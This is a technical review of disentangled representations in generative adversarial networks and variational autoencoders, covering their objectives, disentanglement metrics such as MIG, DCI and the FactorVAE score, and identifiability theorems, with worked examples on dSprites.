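# Disentangled representations in generative adversarial networks, and whether they can coexist with realistic images

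## What disentanglement is, how GANs and VAEs learn, and how both are scored

A generative model of images is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The list is the latent code, and each number in it is a latent variable. In many trained models, changing one latent variable alters several properties of the picture. A disentangled model has separate latent variables for separate factors of variation, which are the properties that differ between images in a dataset. For example, one variable might set an object's colour and another its position. Such a model lets a user edit one property without changing the others. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, argued that disentanglement should also help a system handle new combinations of familiar properties.

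From 2016 on, most research on disentanglement used one of two kinds of model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder, which maps an image to a latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. GANs made sharper images, but for years they scored worse on disentanglement. Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2020), in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, described this pattern in comparisons of VAE methods with InfoGAN, the best-known GAN built for disentanglement. On one early test, InfoGAN scored 73.5% and β-VAE scored 99.2%. Lin and colleagues called it a misconception to conclude, as many researchers had, that GANs are inherently bad at disentanglement. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative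 Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, had already found InfoGAN ahead on images of teapots.

The low scores could come from adversarial training itself, from the demand for realism, or from the way researchers trained and scored the models in those years. To tell these causes apart, we need to be precise about what the models optimise and what the scores measure.

### A latent traversal on dSprites

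The simplest test case is dSprites, a dataset that Higgins and colleagues made for their β-VAE experiments. It has 737,280 black-and-white 64×64 images, one for every combination of three shapes (heart, oval, square), six scales, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. A program drew the images, so researchers know the true value of every factor in every image.

Disentanglement is the degree to which each latent variable controls or records one factor of variation and no other. For example, suppose a generator takes five latent variables, and one code (a setting of all five) produces an image of a small upright heart near the left edge. Raising the first variable in steps while keeping the other four fixed produces a row of images called a latent traversal. If the heart moves right and nothing else changes, the first variable controls horizontal position. If the heart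 moves, grows and tilts at once, the variable is entangled.

In the traversals that Higgins and colleagues published, β-VAE had one latent variable each for horizontal position, vertical position and scale. In an ordinary VAE, all but one of the latent variables mixed at least two factors. The β-VAE still used two variables for rotation, which roughly recorded the sine and cosine of the angle. Eastwood and Williams explain that one variable may not be enough because an angle lies on a circle, whereas a single latent variable lies on a line under the usual prior, the fixed distribution from which a model draws latent codes to generate new images.

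Statistical independence is not enough for disentanglement. Classical methods such as independent component analysis look for independent variables, but these may not correspond to the factors that produced the images.

In 2018 the field still had no agreed formal definition of disentanglement. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos et al., 2018) proposed one based on symmetries, which are changes that alter one aspect of the world and leave the others alone. Its example is a grid on which an object moves up, down, left and right and changes colour. Under this definition, a representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces and each kind of change affects only one of them. A subspace may have several dimensions, and its axes may point in any direction. No representation can keep a solid object's rotations about three axes in three separate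 subspaces, because turning the object about one axis and then another gives a different result from the same turns in the reverse order.

Most experiments use the narrower definition of disentanglement, one factor per latent variable, which suits drawn shapes better than photographs. Kim and Mnih (2018) also use it in *Disentangling by Factorising*, but call it simplistic because it doesn't allow for factors that correlate or form hierarchies.

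### Controlling an image and reading one

"Disentanglement" covers two aims that are easy to confuse. The first is control, where each input of the generator changes a single factor in the image. The second is reading, where an encoder takes an image and represents each factor in a separate latent variable. In *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning*, Nie, Karras and colleagues (2020) compare the encoder to an art critic, who can tell styles and skills apart but may be unable to paint. They knew of no clear evidence that a better encoder always comes with a better generator.

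The standard disentanglement scores require an encoder. A VAE trains one alongside its generator, but a standard GAN has none. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, did not use those scores because they did not want to put effort into an encoder that was not part of their model. InfoGAN does train a network to recover codes from images, so it can be scored with the standard tests. But a low score may mean only that this network recovers the codes poorly, even if the generator is well disentangled. Nie and colleagues proposed two scores, MIG-gen and L2-gen, that measure generator control directly.

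### The GAN loss

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up training as a game between a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $z$ is a latent code from the prior, $G(z)$ is a generated image, and $D$ outputs the probability that its input is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the objective, by assigning high probabilities to real images and low ones to generated images, and adjusting the generator to lower it. This training signal is called the adversarial loss. Early in training, when generated images are poor and the discriminator assigns them probabilities near zero, the signal to the generator is weak, so in practice the generator maximises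 $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

The proof in the same paper shows what the game rewards. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images. Put that back into the formula, and the generator's loss becomes

$$-\log 4 + 2 \cdot \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g\big)$$

The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance-like quantity that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. With unlimited capacity, the generator is therefore optimal only when its images have exactly the same distribution as real images. In this literature, realism means how closely these two distributions match. The loss has no term for the role of any single latent variable.

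### The VAE objective

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, took a different route. For each image $x$, their encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every latent variable. The model draws a code $z$ from that small cloud, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from it. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

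The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ is from the prior $p(z)$, usually a standard normal. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability the model assigns to the image.

The KL term penalizes the encoder for storing information in the latent variables. For a single variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \log \sigma^2 - 1)$. If the encoder outputs $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image, the penalty is zero and the variable carries no information. If it outputs a more precise value, such as $\mu = 2$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, the penalty is about 3.8. Using a latent variable therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than the penalty.

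### β-VAE: a higher price on information

Higgins and colleagues changed one thing. They multiplied the KL term by a number β greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

Higgins and colleagues used β = 4 on dSprites and β = 250 on photographs of faces. Disentanglement rises with β at first, then falls because a code with too little capacity has to combine several factors. Raising β also blurs the images, since the limited code loses fine detail. They report that the sharpest reconstructions often came from entangled models.

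Kim and Mnih traced both effects to a single identity. Averaged over the dataset, the KL term splits into two parts:

$$I(x; z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first part is the mutual information between image and code, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The second measures how far the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, $q(z)$, is from the prior, whose latent variables are independent. A large β penalizes both heavily. Penalizing the second part helps disentanglement by pushing the latent variables towards independence, but penalizing the first removes information about the image from the code, which blurs the reconstruction.

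Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the second part again and singled out the total correlation, which measures how far the joint distribution of the latent variables is from the product of their separate distributions. Their β-TCVAE and Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE both put the extra weight on this quantity alone. On dSprites, FactorVAE reached a mean disentanglement score of about 0.82, against 0.73 for β-VAE at about the same reconstruction error. So at least part of the blur in β-VAE came from penalizing more than the total correlation, and disentanglement did not require it. FactorVAE estimates total correlation with a discriminator, which learns to tell real codes from codes with shuffled entries. This is the technique behind GANs, applied to ten-number codes instead of images, and Kim and Mnih found that training was stable there.

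### InfoGAN: a reward for readable codes

A year before β-VAE, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, had started from a gap in the adversarial loss: it leaves the generator free to use its input in any way at all, however tangled. They split the input into unstructured noise $z$ and a short code $c$, whose entries are meant for the factors of variation. The split alone does nothing, since the generator can ignore $c$ and still make perfect images. So they added a reward, with weight λ, for mutual information between the code and the image:

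$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D, G) - \lambda \, I\big(c; G(z, c)\big)$$

where $V(D, G)$ is the ordinary GAN loss.

Mutual information is hard to compute here. It equals $H(c) - H(c|x)$, the uncertainty about the code before seeing the image minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and the second quantity requires the true probability of every code given an image. InfoGAN replaces this unknown distribution with the output of a network $Q$. In each training step the program draws a code, generates an image from it, and passes the image to $Q$, which outputs a probability for each possible code. The program drew the code itself, so it can check the guess without any human labels. On average, no guess can beat the true probabilities, and therefore

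$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c|x)\big] + H(c) \;\le\; I\big(c; G(z, c)\big)$$

Training raises the left-hand side by adjusting both $Q$ and the generator. $Q$ gets better at recovering the code from an image, and the generator makes images from which the code is easier to recover. $Q$ adds little computation because it shares all but its last layers with the discriminator.

A code with ten equally likely values has entropy $H(c) = \log 10 \approx 2.30$. If the image reveals nothing about the code, $Q$ does best by assigning 1/10 to every value, and the bound is $-2.30 + 2.30 = 0$. If $Q$ identifies the value with certainty every time, the bound reaches its maximum of 2.30. When Chen and colleagues trained an InfoGAN with such a code on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the bound quickly climbed to about 2.30. In an ordinary GAN with a $Q$ network attached, but no reward to the generator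 for raising the bound, the code and the image shared little information. In the InfoGAN, changing the ten-valued code mostly changed which digit appeared, and two continuous codes controlled the digit's slant and width. Kim and Mnih later repeated the experiment and found that the codes did not separate these features consistently from run to run.

Lin and colleagues point out that a readable code need not be disentangled. Suppose each of two codes changes both slant and width, in different proportions. $Q$ can still recover both codes' values from the image, so the reward is just as high.

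A β above 1 also lowers the mutual information between image and code, while InfoGAN's λ raises it. The two quantities are not quite the same, since the VAE's relates real images to their encodings and InfoGAN's relates sampled codes to the images made from them. Still, only the β-VAE's objective rewards discarding detail, which may be one reason why disentanglement made images blurrier in VAEs but not in InfoGAN.

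### StyleGAN's mapping network and W space

Karras and colleagues redesigned the generator without changing the adversarial loss. In their StyleGAN, an eight-layer mapping network turns the 512 numbers from the prior into 512 others, which adjust the strength of image features at every layer of the generator. These intermediate codes form W space, which is meant to avoid a constraint on the prior. Samples from a fixed prior have to produce each combination of factors as often as it appears in the training data. If a set of face photographs contains no long-haired men, the map from the prior to images must bend around the gap, which mixes hair length with masculinity. W space has no fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending. Karras and colleagues expected training to favour this because realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled code.

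### Disentanglement scores

Latent traversals are easy to inspect but hard to compare across hundreds of models, so researchers turned to numerical scores. The common scores need a dataset with known factors. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) groups them by method. Some hold a factor fixed and observe the latent variables, while others build a table that relates every latent variable to every factor and reduce it to one number.

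Kim and Mnih compute the FactorVAE score from batches of images that share the value of one factor, say scale, and differ at random in everything else. They encode each batch and divide each latent variable by its standard deviation over the whole dataset. The latent variable that varies least within the batch should be the one that encodes scale, and its index paired with the label "scale" counts as one vote. They used batches of 100 images and 800 votes. Each latent variable is assigned the factor it was paired with most often, and the score is the share of votes that match this assignment. A perfect code scores 1, and random guessing among $K$ factors scores $1/K$.

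The mutual information gap (MIG), from the 2018 paper of Chen and colleagues, starts from a table. For each factor $v_k$, find the latent variable that carries the most information about it and the runner-up, subtract, and divide by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$ so that the result lies between 0 and 1. MIG is the average over factors:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{\text{first}}; v_k) - I(z_{\text{second}}; v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

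The subtraction penalises a code that spreads one factor over several latent variables. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) still uses MIG, scoring several VAE variants once on the encoder's means and once on sampled codes, where noise lowers the score.

DCI disentanglement, from Eastwood and Williams, asks how many factors each latent variable helps to predict. They train one regression model per factor to predict it from the code, and record the importance $R_{ij}$ of latent variable $i$ for factor $j$. Dividing each row by its sum gives proportions $P_{ij}$, and the score of latent variable $i$ is one minus their entropy:

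$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

A variable that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a variable that matters equally for all factors scores 0. The overall score averages these scores, weighting each variable by its share of the total importance, so unused variables hardly count. The C and I in DCI stand for completeness (whether a single variable captures each factor) and informativeness (how well the code predicts the factors).

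A hypothetical model of dSprites, with shape left out, has four latent variables. The first records only scale and the second only rotation. The other two record position along the diagonals, so changing either one moves the object both horizontally and vertically.

| Latent variable | Scale | Rotation | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Score $D_i$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
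| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

For the third variable, the entropy of two equal halves is 0.5 with base-4 logarithms, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The weighted average is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. The FactorVAE score would also be about 0.75, since votes on the two position factors fall on either diagonal by chance and are correct half the time. MIG is lower. If the first two variables each remove 90% of the uncertainty about their factor, the gaps are 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0, and MIG is 0.45. The code still contains all the information about position, and its diagonal axes would be acceptable under the 2018 definition by Higgins and colleagues. A middling score can therefore mean that a model's axes are not aligned with the factors, and scores from different metrics are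 not on the same scale.

### FID and the benchmark datasets

The usual score for realism is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and collects the network's internal features. For each set of images it then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features, and compares real ($r$) with generated ($g$):

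$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, and 0 means that the two sets match in mean and covariance. Karras and colleagues lowered FID on a set of face photographs from 8.04 to 4.40 with StyleGAN. FID is computed from images, not latent codes, so a model with an excellent FID can have any degree of entanglement.

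Known factors and realistic images seldom come in the same dataset. Nie and colleagues complained in 2020 that the usual disentanglement datasets had low resolution and mostly lacked photorealism. These are the ones that recur in the experiments:

- dSprites: 737,280 black-and-white images of a heart, oval or square, with five known factors.
- Cars3D: 17,568 renderings of 183 car models, each from 24 directions and 4 camera heights.
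- Shapes3D: 480,000 colour images of one object in a bare room, with known shape, scale, orientation, and colours of floor, wall and object.
- MPI3D: a robot arm that holds an object, with seven known factors, in versions that range from simple renderings to real photographs.
- CelebA: 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, without true values for continuous factors such as pose, so researchers mostly judge disentanglement there by looking at latent traversals.

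## Mathematical results: why an adversarial loss does not fix the latent axes

A GAN's loss depends only on the distribution of generated images, so all generators that turn the prior into the same distribution have the same loss, however differently they use their latent variables. Several theorems describe how large this set of generators is and which extra assumptions narrow it to one.

### Rotating the latent code

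Suppose a generator $G$ takes two latent variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The first sets an object's colour and the second its size, so $G$ is perfectly disentangled. Now build a second generator that rotates the code by 45 degrees before passing it to $G$:

$$G'(z_1, z_2) = G\!\left(\frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Each rotated number has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and the covariance of the two is ½ − ½ = 0. The two are jointly Gaussian, so they are again independent standard Gaussians. $G'$ therefore makes every image as often as $G$ does. The best discriminator is the same for both generators, and so are the adversarial loss and the FID.

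The latent traversals differ, however, because each input of $G'$ changes both factors. In $G$, raising $z_1$ from 0 to 1 while $z_2$ stays at 0 moves the colour setting from 0 to 1 and leaves size unchanged. In $G'$, the same step moves both colour and size to 0.71. Raising $z_2$ instead moves colour to −0.71 and size to 0.71.

A real generator needs no extra part for the rotation. Its first layer usually multiplies the code by a matrix of learned weights, and training can build the rotation into that matrix. Every angle gives the same loss, but only multiples of 90 degrees keep the factors separate.

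### The general impossibility theorem

The example relies on the round shape of the Gaussian. A uniform prior on a square looks safer, because a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that other priors have the same problem. Their theorem applies to any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. For every such prior, infinitely many invertible functions $f$ turn the code $z$ into a new code $f(z)$ with the same distribution, while

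$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. In other words, every new variable depends on every old one.

The proof constructs these functions by replacing each latent variable with its percentile, and each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian. It then rotates the code, which leaves the distribution unchanged because the code is now Gaussian. Undoing the first two steps returns the code to the original prior. For example, suppose two latent variables are uniform between 0 and 1. The code (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0, 1.28) in Gaussian values. A 45-degree rotation gives (−0.91, 0.91), and converting back gives (0.18, 0.82). Since the code (0.5, 0.5) maps to itself, raising only the second variable from 0.5 to 0.9 changes both of the new variables.

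The theorem limits every method that learns from images alone. Suppose a method finds a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the true factors $z$. Another process, whose true factors are $f(z)$, would produce the same images equally often, so the method could not tell from the images which process made them. The same code would be entangled with respect to $f(z)$. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data. Locatello and colleagues credit Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) with similar results for nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent signals from an unknown nonlinear mixture.

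The theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent and continuous, that the method has no labels or other information besides the images, and that any kind of process may have made the images. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent variables. The third assumption is the easiest to relax, because real images may come from processes with a special structure. A model can then succeed if it has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, that matches this structure. A bias in the model alone is not enough, since the same bias would give the wrong answer on data with a different structure.

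### InfoGAN's reward and its implicit bias

InfoGAN's reward for mutual information between the code $c$ and the image does not rule out the rotated generator. Write $R$ for the rotation and leave out InfoGAN's unstructured noise. Then

$$I\big(c;\, G(Rc)\big) = I\big(Rc;\, G(Rc)\big) = I\big(c;\, G(c)\big)$$

The first equality holds because $R$ is invertible, so $Rc$ determines $c$. The second holds because $Rc$ has the same distribution as $c$. The same argument works for every function $f$ in the impossibility theorem, so the exact reward is the same for disentangled and thoroughly mixed codes.

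In practice, though, InfoGAN replaces the exact reward with the bound from its network $Q$, and Lin and colleagues showed that the restrictions on $Q$ matter. Let $P(c|x)$ be the true distribution of the codes that could have produced image $x$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c|x)\big] = I(c; x) - H(c) - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(c|x) \,\|\, Q(c|x)\big)\Big]$$

If $Q$ could be any distribution, the best $Q$ would equal $P$ and the last term would vanish. For continuous codes, however, InfoGAN restricts $Q$ to a product of Gaussians, one per latent variable, each with variance 1. The network chooses only the means, and the best choice for each is the average value of that latent variable given the image, $\nu_i(x) = \mathbb{E}[c_i|x]$. This leaves a penalty of

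$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(c|x)}{\prod_i \mathcal{N}\big(c_i;\, \nu_i(x),\, 1\big)}\right]$$

Lin and colleagues call this term an implicit bias. It is zero if the codes that fit an image are distributed as independent Gaussians with variance 1, and positive otherwise. Two generators with the same mutual information can therefore get different rewards.

The restriction also keeps training stable. Mutual information between a continuous code and an image has no upper limit, so an unrestricted reward could grow indefinitely. Lin and colleagues tested this by letting $Q$ use a full covariance matrix in an InfoGAN partly trained on dSprites. The FactorVAE score fell to 0.2, the lowest possible value for five codes, and training broke down. This shows why the reward needs a bound, but it is little evidence about whether the bias helps to align the axes.

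The size of the preference is easier to see after substituting the unit-variance Gaussian into the left-hand side of the identity. With $k$ latent variables and the best means, the reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c|x)\big] = -\frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c - \nu(x) \rVert^2$$

The reward depends only on the squared error of the best guess at the code. Rotations don't change distances, so when the codes are Gaussian, $G$ and $G'$ still get equal rewards, and the implicit bias does not favor either one in the rotation example.

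Mixing the latent variables can change InfoGAN's reward when the codes are uniform, like those between −1 and 1 that Lin and colleagues used in their contrastive version of InfoGAN. Suppose the images reveal the first of two latent variables exactly and nothing about the second. The squared error in recovering the code is then 1/3, the variance of the second variable. If we first mix the code with the 45-degree construction from the impossibility theorem, the error rises to about 0.345. The unmixed generator gets a higher reward, but only by about 0.006. If the images reveal both variables exactly, the error is zero with or without mixing, so neither generator is preferred. InfoGAN therefore has a bias towards some axes, but the bias may be weak, and it shrinks as the codes become easier to recover from the images. Lin and colleagues warned that this bias could have unintended effects on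 disentanglement, and they added an explicit term to separate the codes.

### Why VAEs often find useful axes

VAEs also learn from images alone, so the impossibility theorem covers them. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves that with a Gaussian prior, rotating the latent space leaves the VAE objective unchanged, as long as the encoder's distribution can rotate with it. In a standard VAE it can't, because the encoder uses a separate standard deviation for each latent variable, which makes the covariance matrix of its noise diagonal. The distribution of possible codes for an image can therefore stretch along the latent axes but cannot tilt. Researchers adopted this restriction mainly because it makes computation easier.

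The argument from a diagonal covariance to separate factors has four steps.

1. **Precision has a price.** A trained VAE usually fills some latent variables with pure noise and encodes the others precisely, with standard deviations $\sigma_j$ far below 1. The noise-filled variables then add almost nothing to the KL penalty, and for the precise ones its $\sigma_j^2$ term is negligible. If the means keep their overall size, a fixed penalty therefore fixes the product of the $\sigma_j$. In the experiments of Rolínek and colleagues, this approximation stayed within 3% of the true penalty for at least 90% of training.

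2. **Noise in the code causes errors in the image.** The decoder's Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes as each latent variable changes. Its column $J_j$ describes the effect of latent variable $j$ on all pixels. For small noise, the expected squared error is $\sum_j \lVert J_j \rVert^2 \sigma_j^2$.

3. **Influential variables get more precision.** When the product of the $\sigma_j$ is fixed, the error is smallest if every term in this sum is equal. The smallest error depends on the product of the column lengths $\lVert J_j \rVert$.

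4. **Perpendicular columns minimise that product.** Rotating the latent space changes the lengths of the columns but not the volume of the box they span. By Hadamard's inequality, the product of the lengths is at least this volume, with equality only when the columns are orthogonal.

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns two latent variables into three outputs, $4x + y$, $-3x + y$ and $5x - y$. The squared column lengths are 50 and 3. With $\sigma_x\sigma_y = 1$, the smallest error is $2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3} \approx 24.5$. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error more than doubles, to 52.4. The original columns are not quite perpendicular, so the best rotation would lower the error from 24.5 to about 23.2.

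When two columns are orthogonal, the pixel changes caused by one latent variable have no overall overlap with those caused by the other. A VAE gains from this because it has to reconstruct images from noisy codes. A standard GAN gives its generator the exact code and has no reconstruction error, so its loss doesn't depend on the angles between the columns.

Two experiments removed the diagonal restriction but kept the rest of the method, and disentanglement fell in every comparison. Rolínek and colleagues gave a β-VAE a full covariance matrix. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) replaced the diagonal Gaussian with a more flexible distribution and trained each model with ten random seeds.

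| Experiment | Dataset | Score | Diagonal | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues | dSprites | variant of MIG | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Simon and colleagues | dSprites | DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Simon and colleagues | dSprites | FactorVAE score | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Simon and colleagues | Shapes3D | DCI disentanglement | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Simon and colleagues | Shapes3D | FactorVAE score | 0.84 | 0.71 |

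These results support the explanation, although the runs varied a lot. For the β-VAE on dSprites, the standard deviation of DCI disentanglement was 0.10, about as large as the drop. Rolínek and colleagues also measured how far the decoder's columns were from orthogonal. The distance was 0.76 with a diagonal covariance, 1.73 with a full one and 1.86 for a random decoder. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE, those with more nearly orthogonal columns tended to score higher on disentanglement.

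Later work reached the same mechanism by other routes. According to Simon and colleagues, Reizinger and colleagues (2022) started from the encoder. A diagonal covariance makes the rows of the encoder's Jacobian orthogonal, and when the noise is small the decoder nearly inverts the encoder, so the decoder's columns become orthogonal as well. Kumar and Poole (2020) derived an approximate link between the encoder's covariance and the decoder's derivatives. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, made this link exact. Among Gaussian encoders, the best covariance $\Sigma_x$ for an image $x$ satisfies

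$$\Sigma_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta s^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[J_z^\top J_z - \big(x - g(z)\big)^\top H_z\Big]$$

Here $g(z)$ is the decoded image, $s^2$ is the variance of the pixel noise that the decoder assumes, and $H_z$ contains the decoder's second derivatives. The off-diagonal entries of $J_z^\top J_z$ are the dot products between different columns of $J_z$. An encoder with a diagonal covariance can satisfy the equation only if the right-hand side is also diagonal, so training pushes the decoder toward making it diagonal.

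The equation still does not prove that the columns become orthogonal, because it constrains an average over many codes, and overlaps between columns could cancel against the second-derivative term. Allen therefore assumes that each term is diagonal on its own at every code. Orthogonal columns are also not enough for disentanglement, which Allen defines as the distribution of generated images splitting into independent one-dimensional parts, one per latent variable. Allen proved that this happens if and only if the columns are orthogonal and the strength of each latent variable's effect doesn't depend on the others. If both terms are diagonal as assumed, a VAE meets the first condition exactly and the second approximately.

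### Factors of equal strength

The explanation fails when two factors change the image equally strongly. Suppose colour and size have perpendicular columns of equal length. After a rotation by any angle, the columns are still perpendicular and equally long, so the VAE does not favour any particular rotation. *A Tutorial on VAEs* (2020) gives the general rule that a diagonal covariance fits a decoder whose latent variables act separately, but also fits one with equal strength in all directions.

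Rolínek and colleagues tested this on points from a flat square placed in three-dimensional space, with the coordinates along the square's sides as the two factors. When the sides were equal, a linear β-VAE learned a differently rotated code on each run, with a mean disentanglement score of 0.51. Making one side 1.2 times as long as the other raised the score to 0.76, and a ratio of 1.5 raised it to 0.98.

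Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, fails in the same way. Rolínek and colleagues concluded that a VAE finds sources of variance rather than statistically independent factors. A VAE therefore finds the right factors only if they change the image in roughly perpendicular directions and by different amounts. This helps explain why FactorVAE and β-TCVAE improve on β-VAE by penalising total correlation.

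### Identifiability from orthogonal Jacobians

A model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine its latent variables, apart from trivial changes such as reordering them. Simon and colleagues asked whether orthogonal columns could make a generator identifiable if they held exactly instead of as a tendency. Their theorem says yes, even when the factors are statistically dependent, under three conditions:

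- The generator is smooth and invertible, and the columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal at every code. (Strictly, it must be real-analytic, which means that its behaviour near one point determines it everywhere.)
- Changing several latent variables together brings no new kind of interaction. Formally, the condition concerns the rotation that relates the columns of two candidate generators. If this rotation stays constant to every order as any single variable changes, it must also stay constant as several change at once.
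- All combinations of factor values are possible. Each latent variable has a limited range, and it can take any value in that range whatever the values of the others.

Any two generators that meet these conditions and produce the same distribution of images differ only in the order of their latent variables and the scale used for each.

The third condition handles the case where the VAE fails. Suppose colour and size each range from −1 to 1 and affect the image equally strongly. A generator with rotated inputs still has orthogonal columns. But to produce the same images, its two inputs would have to fill a diamond, in which the first can reach its extreme value only when the second is zero. Some combinations of inputs are then impossible, which violates the third condition, so the theorem excludes this generator. The bent codes from the impossibility theorem fill the whole square, but they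 break one of the conditions on the columns.

The proof uses the same geometry. After rescaling, each model's codes fill a cube, and the function that converts one model's codes into the other's maps the cube to itself. This function must send faces to faces and edges to edges, so it cannot mix the variables along an edge. Edges in all directions meet at a corner. The second condition extends the result from each direction separately to all directions together, and smoothness extends it from the corner to the whole cube.

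Factors may be correlated as long as every combination can occur. Hair length and gender, for example, are statistically related but could still count as separate factors. A set of face photographs with no long-haired men, the case that motivated StyleGAN's W space, would violate this condition. Simon and colleagues also proved a version for independent latent variables with unlimited range, but this version allows at most one of them to be Gaussian. It therefore does not cover a standard GAN prior, in which all the latent variables are Gaussian.

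Simon and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Locatello and colleagues allow any generative process, while Simon and colleagues restrict the processes, which amounts to an inductive bias. The factors that people care about may not satisfy this restriction. For example, two lamps that shine on the same wall brighten the same pixels, so their columns overlap, although most people would call the lamps' brightnesses separate factors. Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a factor, not as a property to check in each dataset, so the factors their theorem guarantees to recover may differ from the ones a person would name.

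They tested the theorem with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn a simple distribution into the distribution of the data and give the exact probability density of each data point. The data were 10,000 points with three, six or nine factors, produced by functions with orthogonal columns. Half of the models were ordinary flows. The other half had an additional penalty that Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021:

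$$\sum_j \log \lVert J_j \rVert - \log \lvert \det J \rvert$$

This penalty compares the two sides of Hadamard's inequality, so it is zero only when the columns are orthogonal. If we use the area spanned by the columns instead of the determinant, the two-variable decoder from Rolínek and colleagues has a penalty of 0.06 before its 45-degree rotation and 0.82 after.

Across 720 trained models, the flows with and without the penalty fitted the data about equally well, but only those with the penalty reliably recovered the factors. With six independent factors, the mean DCI disentanglement was 0.15 for ordinary flows and 0.89 for penalised ones, compared with 0.48 for a VAE and 0.68 for β-TCVAE. Penalised flows did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. Results were worse with nine factors, partly because training sometimes got stuck on codes that folded over themselves.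 To prevent this, Simon and colleagues added a term that used some knowledge of the factors' range.

The ordinary flows also show that independent latent variables are not enough to separate the factors. Like VAEs, these flows have a factorised prior and a training loss that penalises dependence between latent variables, but they still mixed the factors. A GAN already draws its latent variables independently, so independence cannot separate its factors either.

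The data in these experiments met the theorem's conditions by construction, so the experiments show that training can find the factors when those conditions hold, but not that photographs meet them. The flows also had only as many outputs as latent variables, and calculating the full Jacobian at every training step would take too much compute for images.

### From theorems to trained networks

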